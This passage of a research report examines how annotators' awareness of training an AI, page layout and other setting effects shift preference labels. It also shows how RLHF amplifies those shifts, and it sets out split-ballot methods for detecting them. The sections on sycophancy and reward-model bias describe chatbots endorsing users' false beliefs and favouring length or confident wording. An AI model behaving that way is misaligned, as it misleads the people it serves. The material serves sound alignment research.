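In a random pair with one person from each group, the person training an AI would be stricter about 60% of the time for an effect of 0.36, and about 69% of the time for an effect of 0.69. These are moderate effects, and the one on unfair offers appeared in all three comparisons. The increase in rejected "fair" offers came mainly from offers of $4, which still leave the proposer with more than the responder.

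People who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves. The groups were large enough that a difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations is unlikely. People training the AI for others had nothing to gain from better offers later, so a plan to get such offers can't explain the whole effect.

But rejecting an offer cost participants very little. The bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, an average loss of about 0.6 cents. In an experiment in India published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues varied the total at stake from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and responders became less likely to reject low offers as the stakes grew. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might care less about training a fair AI if it cost them more.

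### Training an AI and dealing with one

Treiman and colleagues varied both whether participants knew their choices would train an AI and whether the offers they received came from an AI or a person. Participants treated the two kinds of offer much alike, so the effect came from knowing they were training an AI rather than from having one as a partner.

Other research does find that people respond differently to AI and human partners. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that, in five games, people made decisions that lowered payoffs when an AI was deciding for the other side. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged it more socially appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants may have reacted weakly because they saw only an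 outline of a head, not a face.

For preference labels, the purpose of the task is more relevant than the partner. An annotator comparing two emails has no opponent, and an AI usually wrote both.

### Being watched, being reminded or wanting to help

The experiments show that the announcement and its reminders changed behaviour, but not why. In every round, participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", while the control group saw neither. The webcam might have made participants feel watched and so act more fairly, even if no AI were being trained. A control group that saw the webcam with a different caption would have helped to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that one is training an AI.

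Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who is told that their answers will train an AI, and then receives a series of very low offers, could easily guess that the study is about fairness. If they then answered in a way meant to look good to the researchers, that would be social desirability bias.

A variation of the experiment makes it harder to believe that people were mainly trying to help others. TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the research, describes a version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI after training. The results were very similar, even though rejecting an offer could not get anyone in the study a better one. Participants may have thought of people outside the study, doubted what they were told, or simply reacted to the idea of teaching.

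### Fairness that outlasted the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly.

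The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

Habit is only one possible explanation for the persistence. People who remembered turning down $2 the previous time may have done it again to be consistent, and some may not have believed that the training was over. The result also covers only those who accepted the invitation to return, and people who care a lot about fairness, or about the study, may have been more likely to accept.

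If the effect lasts in annotation too, people would not immediately go back to labeling as they otherwise would after a notice about AI training is removed. The effect could also carry over to other tasks, so an annotator who spends a month teaching a chatbot to be cautious might favor cautious answers in a later project that asks only which answer they personally like.

### Intuition or calculation

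In the early experiments, players could reject low offers to increase their later earnings, since a player who taught the AI to propose $5 instead of $2 would earn more in the next session. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed this incentive in three experiments. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them, and they or other people in the study would later make offers to that AI.

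Suppose a participant receives an offer of $2. If they accept, they get $2 now and teach the AI to accept $2, so in the next session they can offer it $2 and keep $8. Rejecting the offer would lose them the $2 and train a tougher opponent. Someone training the AI for their own later session would therefore make the most money by accepting every offer.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections are good evidence that participants were not carefully maximising their own earnings. They are weaker evidence of intuition, because someone with goals other than money can deliberate and still decide to give up $2 so that the AI learns to reject unfair offers.

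Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests in WashU's article that participants may not have been trying to improve AI at all, and that the setting may simply have brought out their tendency to reject unfair offers. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said. But the control group saw the same offers and rejected fewer of them, so mentioning AI training must have strengthened that tendency, perhaps by drawing attention to fairness.

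These explanations lead to different predictions for annotation. If people are consciously trying to shape the AI, telling them how it learns should change what they do. If the notice only reminds them of a norm, the details of the training should matter little, and any other reminder of the norm might have the same effect.

### A distorted preference or a better one

Treiman and colleagues present the changed behaviour as a problem for AI that learns from human choices. It clearly is one for a company that wants to predict which offers people will accept in private, because a model trained on people who thought they were teaching an AI would overestimate rejections. But a company that wants an AI to propose reasonable splits might learn more from those people than from the control group, because they were showing how they thought an AI should behave.

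Whether a label is wrong therefore depends on what the developer wants from annotators, who can play the different roles Coyne distinguishes. People can also hold both preferences sincerely. An annotator may enjoy a chatbot that praises their business plan and still not want it to praise everyone's. They would choose the flattering answer if asked "Which answer would you like to receive?" and the critical one if asked to help train a chatbot for the public.

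Annotators who know they are training an AI could produce better data, but they could also make a chatbot too cautious. Someone locked out of their own flat would be grateful for advice on picking a lock, but the same person, as an annotator, may imagine a burglar reading it and mark the answer down. If most annotators did this, the labels would understate how often the advice is useful.

Fairness is unusually simple in the ultimatum game, where an even split is the obvious standard. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with allocating donated kidneys, where people disagree over how much weight to give to waiting time, age and urgency. The landlord emails resemble the kidney case, since one annotator may want to teach honesty, another loyalty to the tenant, and a third politeness. Reminding annotators that their labels will train an AI could then increase disagreement, because each would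 push harder for a different norm.

Some people will also teach norms that the developer doesn't want. When Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Paid annotators may be less likely to do this, because Tay's users were a self-selected crowd and, being anonymous, had less to lose.

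Even well-meaning annotators may exaggerate. Suppose five people rate an answer from 0 to 100 and the developer takes the average. Four of them average 45, and the fifth thinks the answer deserves 60. An honest 60 brings the average to 48, while a 100 brings it to 56, closer to the fifth annotator's real opinion. Annotators have a reason to do this only if they want to affect the AI rather than just report an opinion. A plain choice between two answers gives them less room to exaggerate.

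### From bargaining to preference labels

The ultimatum game studies are good evidence that people may act differently when they know an AI is learning from them. They don't establish the size or direction of the effect for preference labels.

The effect might be smaller for annotators, partly because the question "Which answer is better?" already asks for a judgment about what an AI should do. In the game, people in the control group were deciding whether to take some money, and the mention of training gave that decision a second purpose. Annotators have that purpose from the start. The notice might matter more when the question is personal, such as "Which answer do you prefer?"

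There is also a reason to expect a larger effect. Participants in the game gave up money, though very little, to act on their idea of fairness. An annotator normally gives up nothing by choosing the more principled of two emails, so even a weak wish to set a good example could determine the label.

The comparison with a control group is also hard to apply to commercial annotation, because almost everyone there knows or suspects that the labels will train an AI. If this knowledge shifts preferences, it probably shifts them across the whole dataset. In practice, the prominence of the purpose varies, and so does whom annotators imagine using the result.

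Annotators may also misunderstand how an AI learns from them. Treiman and colleagues never told participants whether their AI would imitate them, try to please them or try to maximise its own earnings, and they expect that people would adapt their behaviour to whichever they were told. An annotator might choose "much better" to influence the AI more strongly, not knowing that many developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred.

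The contrast is sharpest between hired annotators and ordinary users. A ChatGPT user who sees two versions of an email to their landlord, one honest and one containing a bluff, will probably pick the one they want to send, perhaps without thinking about training. A contractor who sees the same two may pick the one they think a chatbot should write for tenants in general. If the user picks the bluff and the contractor picks the honest email, a developer who pools their labels will treat the difference as random disagreement about quality, even though the two people judged the emails by different standards.

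## How a shift in labels reaches the trained model

Random errors in labels mostly average out as a dataset grows, but a shift in one direction does not. A developer who mistakes the difference between users and contractors for random disagreement will probably expect it to average out too. Training on the shifted labels can turn a slight lean among annotators into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

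### Scattered errors and a shared lean

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the short landlord email, A, but one click in ten, at random, selects the email the annotator didn't prefer. A's share of the clicks becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The Bradley-Terry model still scores A higher, but A's lead shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

Suppose annotators would otherwise split evenly, but a change to the page leads 53% of them to choose the long email, B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same figures to illustrate their hypothesis about strained annotators. The two scores should be equal, but the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, in B's favour. One such pair hardly matters, but if the new page favours the longer answer in thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to reward length itself.

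Random errors can also distort the scores if the errors are more common in some comparisons than in others. If annotators judge short answers carefully but guess when both answers are long, the reward model will learn to give quality less weight in long answers.

### From a score gap to the chatbot's answers

If RLHF makes an answer g times as probable as it was under the starting model, the penalty subtracted from its score is L × ln(g), where L is the strength of the penalty. Training has reached its optimum when shifting probability from one answer to another no longer helps. For the two emails, this means

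r(B) − L × ln(g(B)) = r(A) − L × ln(g(A)).

Rearranging gives

g(B) / g(A) = e^(gap / L), where gap = r(B) − r(A).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(gap / L). With a gap of 0.12 and an L of 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. If the starting model wrote the two emails equally often, the trained model would write B 77% of the time, although only 53% of annotators chose it.

Random errors do much less damage in this calculation. A gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the better email, A, by about a million, and a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about 35,000. Either way, a model that started with even odds would almost always write A.

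The factor depends heavily on L. OpenAI's penalty for InstructGPT corresponds to an L of about 0.02. At that value, the same gap of 0.12 would give a factor of about 400.

Real training is unlikely to match these figures. The formula assumes that the reward model fits the annotators' choices on this pair exactly, but a reward model fits thousands of pairs at once and only approximates each. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs have limited time and computing power. A chatbot can also write many answers besides these two, including some that score well without being long.

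The effect also depends on the starting model, because training multiplies the existing odds of a habit. Multiplying the odds by 3.3 raises a habit from 50% of answers to 77%, but from 1% to only about 3%.

### Biases planted in the labels

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested what happens when labels contain a known bias. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the chatbot on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as the calculation above.

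The researchers signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans. Sixty simulated annotators voted on pairs of answers. On average, they favoured women's names strongly enough that an answer with a woman's name would win 73% of votes against an otherwise equal answer with a man's name. Their average bias towards names associated with Black Americans was about as strong, but a third of the annotators favoured names associated with white Americans.

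Before training, a 0.5-billion-parameter model used each group of names about half the time. Afterwards, it gave women's names a 96% probability and names associated with Black Americans a 99% probability. In pairs that differed only in the racial association of the name, the favoured name had won about 67% of the votes. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

Differences between annotators can't reach the chatbot in the same way. The chatbot receives the prompt but not information about who judged the answers, so it can only reflect a bias that remains when all the votes are combined. An annotation page that influences everyone in the same direction produces this kind of bias.

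Ferrara and colleagues also used 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators, who favoured much longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting at roughly the same rate, 73%. Training lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens on average, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. Equally strong preferences in the labels can therefore have very different effects on a chatbot's answers. Some of the preference for length may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

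### From agreeable labels to sycophancy

A setting could also favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically when this makes a chatbot sycophantic, which they define as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can, and the chatbot confirms it.

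The first part of their argument concerns the reward model. It uses every pair in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Each pair has some log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and there are enough of them, the average of these log-odds equals the reward model's mean score for agreeing answers minus its mean score for correcting ones. Anything in the setting that raises the average therefore raises the reward for agreement relative to correction.

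Even when annotators choose agreeing answers most of the time, correcting answers can get the higher mean score. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of every ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement is about −0.09, so correcting answers score higher on average.

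Shapira and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, RLHF increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the average of e^(r / L) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward score and L is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a strong penalty, this is nearly the same as comparing mean scores. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high scores can determine whether sycophancy increases.

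Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten of its corrections score 0, but one in ten is excellent and scores 3. With an L of 2, training raises agreement to 55%. With an L of 0.5, training lowers it to 15%, because the model learns to write the excellent corrections. The same labels can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on how hard the developer trains it.

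The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

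This supports the part of the theory in which scores influence answers. It does not show that annotators' bias caused the scores, because the researchers did not measure that bias. They also used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so the reward models may have been responding to a more encouraging style rather than to agreement.

### Judging answers to one's own question

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they find it kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when annotators judge answers to their own prompts. The researchers therefore conjecture, but do not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than having someone else do the labelling.

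Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some indirect evidence. They used an AI grader to score how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

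| Dataset | Who judged | Gap overall | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, because users there vote on answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators. The two answers in each Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

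The overall gaps are modest, partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and about 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They also point out that even with good labels, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if most users in the dataset are right.

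### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. Before training, he swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Because he introduced these errors artificially, the experiment does not measure how many labels would change in any real setting. Some of the original labels were also wrong, perhaps 10% to 15% by Wu's estimate.

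Flipping about 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a similar figure, 22%, when 80% of annotators prefer one answer.

If every gap shrinks by half, the order of the answers stays the same, and a developer could compensate in RLHF by halving the penalty. The harm comes from changes in the order. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's ranking reversed on about 11% of test pairs, although some of those reversals may reflect the randomness of training.

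In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal and changed the smaller model's verdicts on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact and changed the verdicts on 23%. Wu says this is because close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns.

That explanation is incomplete. The model learns little from a clear pair with a correct label, but flipping that label produces a very large penalty and should pull the scores strongly in the wrong direction. The result would be worrying if it held up, because page layout and similar influences should sway annotators most when they are nearly indifferent.

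### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu also tested whether reward models trained on flipped labels choose worse answers. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had every reward model choose the best answer from groups of up to 64. He then scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on unflipped labels.

By this measure, choosing from 64 answers improved the result by 0.335 points with the undamaged model and, as expected, by almost nothing with the model trained on 50% flipped labels, since flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which answer people preferred. The test also favours the undamaged model, because that model scores the answers it chose.

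For every reward model, including the one trained on noise, the top score rose as the model chose from larger groups. The highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of four, whatever the numbers measure. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores can't tell real improvement from this effect.

### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. At 10%, the model reversed its ranking of about 11% of pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

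With a setting effect, a reward model's accuracy on test labels can even improve as the model gets worse. If the test labels come from the same page as the training labels, they contain the same shift. In the example where 53% choose the long email, a reward model that ignores length would match the labels on half of such pairs, while one that always favours the longer answer would match 53%. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with real annotators, the smaller model similarly predicted choices about 13 percentage points more accurately when one answer was much longer than the other.

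When annotators share a preference for a trait, more labels of the same kind can't show whether that preference is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels would look the same whether every annotator was equally biased towards the trait or the trait really made answers better. The developer has to decide how much of the preference to keep, or collect evidence from another source.

A reward model's accuracy can mislead even when the labels are unbiased. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that accuracy alone can poorly predict how well a chatbot will perform after training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites evidence that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger chatbots. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), by contrast, benchmark scores strongly predicted how well reward models chose the best of several answers. Results in RLHF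 also depended on whether the reward model and the chatbot came from the same model family. But even a good benchmark will not reveal a setting effect that is also present in its own labels.

### Which effects a model can learn

The effects of the annotation setting most likely to reach the chatbot are those that correlate with a feature of the answers, such as length or tone. The reward model can learn that an answer was long, but it can't learn directly that the answer appeared on the left, because the training record normally leaves out position.

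| Effect on annotators | What the reward model can learn from it | Does randomisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| They favour the left answer, and one model's answers always appear there | A preference for that model's style | Yes, randomising sides turns it into random error |
| They judge an answer more harshly after a good one | A preference for answers that tended to follow bad ones | Yes, on average, if the order of items is random |
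| They give every answer half a point more | Nothing about which of two answers is better, unless scores reach the top of the scale | There is nothing to remove |
| They break forced ties by choosing the longer answer | A preference for length | No |
| They mistake a confident tone for accuracy | A preference for confident wording | No |
| They follow a model's suggested label | The suggesting model's preferences | No |

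In NVIDIA's earlier dataset, the second response won about 53% of the time. If position explains this, the shift is as large as the one in the calculation above, and training could amplify it if one model's answers always came second.

Randomizing where a long answer appears and who judges it can't remove the effect of its length, because every annotator sees the length along with the answer. Developers have to deal with such effects in other ways.

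Whether a reward model learns an effect also depends on its design. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score answers through a fixed list of qualities. Such a model is less able to learn a bias in the labels that depends on something missing from the list. An ordinary reward model takes the whole text as input, so it has much more to learn from.

Current reward models favour several of the features that a setting could promote. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for the origin of such biases in reward models' training data, where chosen and rejected answers can differ in superficial features. Neither paper shows that the annotation setting was responsible.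 Annotators might favour long answers in any setting, or the long answers in the data might have been better.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have collected human preference labels for the same AI answers in different settings and then trained a language model on each set of labels. Several studies cover part of this.

The comparison of ratings and choices by Bansal and colleagues comes closest, because they followed both formats through to the selected answers. The format used for the final evaluation still mattered when they fine-tuned a model instead of only selecting answers. But GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels, so the study can't show how a change of format affects people. The study also used nearly twice as many choices (46,500) as ratings (24,600), which may have given the reward model trained on choices an advantage.

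In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated the toxicity of AI answers on a five-point scale. The researchers then merged options to create three-point and two-point versions of the ratings, dropping neutral ratings from the two-point version, and trained language models on each version. Training on the five-point version reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the two-point version. This result shows what a developer loses by discarding detail after ratings are collected, but people who see only two options might judge differently.

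*RLHS* (2025) compares training on immediate feedback with training on delayed feedback. For the delayed feedback, a real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and a language model simulates what happens next. The evaluator, who may be a person or another model, then judges the advice knowing whether the product met the user's needs. Delaying feedback this way changes what evaluators know as well as when they answer, so it is a much larger change than a new page layout.

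Two studies described earlier used human labels from different settings, but neither trained a chatbot. Kern and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a system to steer a van in a game, and labels that followed the intended rule more closely sometimes led to worse driving. Even a large, well-measured shift in labels may therefore not be enough to predict how the trained system will behave.

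## How setting effects can be detected and reduced

A developer who has only the finished labels can't tell whether annotators like long answers or the annotation page made long answers look better. Survey researchers test for such effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Developers can likewise randomly assign annotators to different versions of the page and compare their preference labels. Other checks are simpler, but most detect carelessness or confusion rather than a shift that all annotators share.

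### A split-ballot experiment

Suppose a developer's page shows each answer in a small box, so annotators have to scroll to read the end of a long one. The developer suspects that this hides faults in long answers, such as the invented lease clause in email B. To test this, the developer builds a second page that shows both answers in full and randomly assigns each annotator to one of the two pages. The pairs of answers, guidelines, pay and deadlines stay the same. Before collecting any labels, the developer decides to compare how often annotators on each page choose the longer answer.

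If one vendor's staff used the old page and another's used the new one, any difference in their judgments could come from the vendors rather than the page. Switching everyone to the new page on a certain date has a similar problem, because the prompts and the models that write the answers also change over time. Annotators on the same team may discuss the page, so a developer may prefer to assign whole teams to one page or the other, but the experiment then needs many teams as well as many annotators.

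The developer should also apply the same exclusion rules to both groups and check how many people each group loses. If the losses are uneven, as in one of the delivery game experiments, the remaining participants may not be comparable across groups.

The share of longer answers shows the direction of a shift but not how many labels would change. To measure that, the developer needs a third group that also uses the old page. Two groups will disagree on some pairs even when they use the same page, and only the disagreement beyond that is due to the new page. The experiments on layouts and response formats by Kern, Bansal and their colleagues lacked this baseline.

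### How many labels the experiment needs

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 50% of the time on one page and 53% on the other. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent labels needed for each page is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

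where p and q are the two shares. For 50% and 53%, n is about 4,350.

Labels from the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes long answers will choose them repeatedly. If each annotator labels 50 pairs and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The developer then needs about 15,000 labels for each page, from 300 annotators. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a value of 0.01 would reduce the number of labels to about 6,500.

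The developer can avoid collecting most of these labels by having each annotator judge 25 pairs on each of the two pages. An annotator's preference for long answers then raises both of their shares equally, so it does not affect the difference between them.

| Shares to tell apart | Total labels, one page per person | Total labels, both pages per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 53% | 30,000 | 8,300 |
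| 50% and 55% | 10,800 | 3,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 2,700 | 750 |

The last column applies only if everyone reacts to the new page the same way. If some people react strongly and others not at all, the developer needs more annotators. Half of the annotators should start with the new page and half with the other, so that fatigue affects both pages equally.

Some settings can't be switched partway through a study for the same annotator. An annotator who has learned a definition of "helpful" can't forget it for the second half of the study. A notice about AI training may also have a lasting effect, as it seemed to in the ultimatum game. For these settings, each annotator should see only one version.

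A developer can also test several features at once. For example, two page layouts, two wordings of the question and two time limits make eight combinations. If the software assigns people to these at random, every label helps estimate all three effects.

### Estimating a lean to one side

Testing for a preference for the left or right answer doesn't need a second page. If the software randomly decides which answer goes on the left and records the decision, the developer can add a position term, b, to the Bradley-Terry model:

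P(left answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b))),

where d is the left answer's score minus the right answer's score. If two answers are equally good, d is 0, and a 54% share for the left answer gives b = ln(0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.16.

Developers can estimate the position effect, b, even when one answer is better than the other. Suppose email A beats email B 60% of the time when A is on the left and 52% of the time when it is on the right. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.41 and 0.08. Their average, 0.24, is A's lead over B, and half their difference, 0.16, is b. If A had always been on the left, the developer would have seen only the 60% and attributed all 0.41 to A's quality.

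When answers are placed at random, a position bias of this size hardly affects the scores. The term is therefore mainly useful as a sign that people may not be reading both answers, or as a correction for older data in which one model appeared more often on one side. It also assumes that the bias is the same for every annotator and every pair. A developer could fit a separate b for quick annotators or long answers, since position may matter more in those cases.

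A position term can't correct for length. But if the developer has randomly assigned two pages, the model can also include a term for how much more one page favours long answers than the other. That term measures only the difference between the pages, so the developer still has to decide which page gives length the right weight.

### Finding out what the labels reward

A developer who tests only for length will not notice if an annotation page makes annotators favour another feature, such as jokes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for such features without naming them in advance. The method converts the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then describes each difference using about four out of 32 features. A language model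 puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much it raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen.

They applied this to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. In predicting choices, the features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on LMArena and Reddit but less likely to win in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

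These contrasts don't measure setting effects, because the datasets also have different annotators, prompts and answers. The way developers generate answers matters too, because annotators can't express a preference for something that never varies between the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content.

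The method would reveal more about the setting if a developer applied it to both halves of a split-ballot experiment. The answers and the mix of annotators would then be the same, so if annotators favored a feature more often on one page than on the other, that would suggest the page affected their judgments. Movva and colleagues haven't tested this. Their regressions also adjust for length, and a developer would have to drop that adjustment to study the scrolling boxes.

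The descriptions of features also need care. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, the researchers thought these answers more likely lost because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. They stress that a feature may correlate with annotators' choices without causing them, but a reward model can learn it anyway.

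### What simpler checks can and cannot detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a pair on the same page | Random or missing preferences | A shift that affects both answers equally |
| Rewording an item | Sensitivity to wording | Which wording gives the better label |
| Recording time per pair | Skimming, and changes in pace over a session | Whether a quick choice was careless or easy |
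| Interviewing annotators about the question | Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | How many labels each reading changes |
| Attention checks | People who don't read | Attentive people whom the page influences |
| Agreement rates | Careless work and ambiguous items | A shift that everyone shares |

Agreement is the most misleading of these checks because it can rise as the labels get worse. If 70% of annotators prefer email A, two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time. If a new page then marks B as "recommended" and 80% choose B, agreement rises to 68%, even though most annotators now choose the email with the invented clause. Small shifts from an even split barely change agreement, which rises from 50% to 50.2% when the share choosing one email goes from 50% to 53%.

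Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. Removing inattentive annotators would therefore leave much of the inconsistency in place.

In interviews, annotators can explain the question in their own words. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey organisations spend weeks or months testing questions this way, then try them on a small group before the full launch. People are less reliable when they explain why they chose an answer, as Wu's swapped choices showed, so interviewers should ask annotators what they think the question means and not rely on the reasons they give for their answers.

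Developers can also check their existing records for setting effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels when guidelines, models or vendor policies change, and for gradual drift within a session. If many annotators change direction on the same day, a shared cause is probably responsible, though it could be the prompts rather than the setting. The researchers would count it against their hypothesis about strain if the drift disappeared after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes.

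### Randomising and redesigning the page

Randomising the order of the pairs and which answer goes on the left takes very little effort, and developers should do it by default. They could also randomise the page design. Suppose one of four designs leads 53% of annotators to choose the long email and the other three produce an even split. If each design supplies a quarter of the labels, the overall share is 50.75%. In the earlier calculation with a penalty strength of 0.1, a chatbot trained only on labels from the biased design would write the long email 77% of the time, and one trained on the mixture would do so about 57% of the time. Mixing doesn't help if all four designs push annotators towards the long email.

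Fixing the annotation page is preferable when its fault is obvious. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions in the question itself instead of behind a link, and writing at an eighth-grade reading level or below, but they knew of no research on whether this improves labels. In surveys, warning people who answered too quickly slowed them down without making them quit.

A 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues recommends letting annotators flag ambiguous instructions early and monitoring their agreement as they work. Flagging is an easy way to find questions that annotators read differently. Monitoring agreement could backfire if supervisors treat any disagreement as a mistake, since annotators may learn to share one another's errors.

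When neither annotation page is obviously at fault, how to choose between them depends on the annotators' role. If annotators apply company policy, experts can carefully label a sample, and the better page is the one whose labels match the experts' more often. If annotators stand in for users, the developer could check which page's labels better predict what users do later, such as whether they send a drafted email or rewrite it.

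### Filtering and correcting labels

Filtering removes annotators who contradict themselves or fail checks. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can change the majority verdict on borderline items, but nobody has shown that it improves a reward model. Inconsistent annotators are also hard to avoid recruiting, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little of the inconsistency in the same study.

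Filtering by agreement is riskier because it can remove the annotators who were not swayed by the interface. If a "recommended" mark draws 80% of annotators to email B, those who ignore the mark and choose A are in the minority. A rule that removes outliers would discard their labels and make the mark's influence look stronger.

Statistical models can separate sources of error without discarding anyone's labels, but they can't isolate the effect of a page that all annotators used. Their results also depend on how error is defined. In the sentence task that Chew and colleagues analysed, errors varied most between items when defined as departures from the consensus, but mostly between annotators when defined as labels that annotators later rejected (a standard deviation of 1.19, against 0.05 between items).

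Developers can also correct labels directly. Movva and colleagues looked for LMArena pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. They flipped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where this contrast was strongest, then trained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

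This is an effective way to change a model, but the researchers had to decide that the voters were wrong. That decision is easy to defend for requests that could cause serious harm. It would be harder to defend for length or warmth, where a developer trying to remove an effect of the interface might also remove a real preference.

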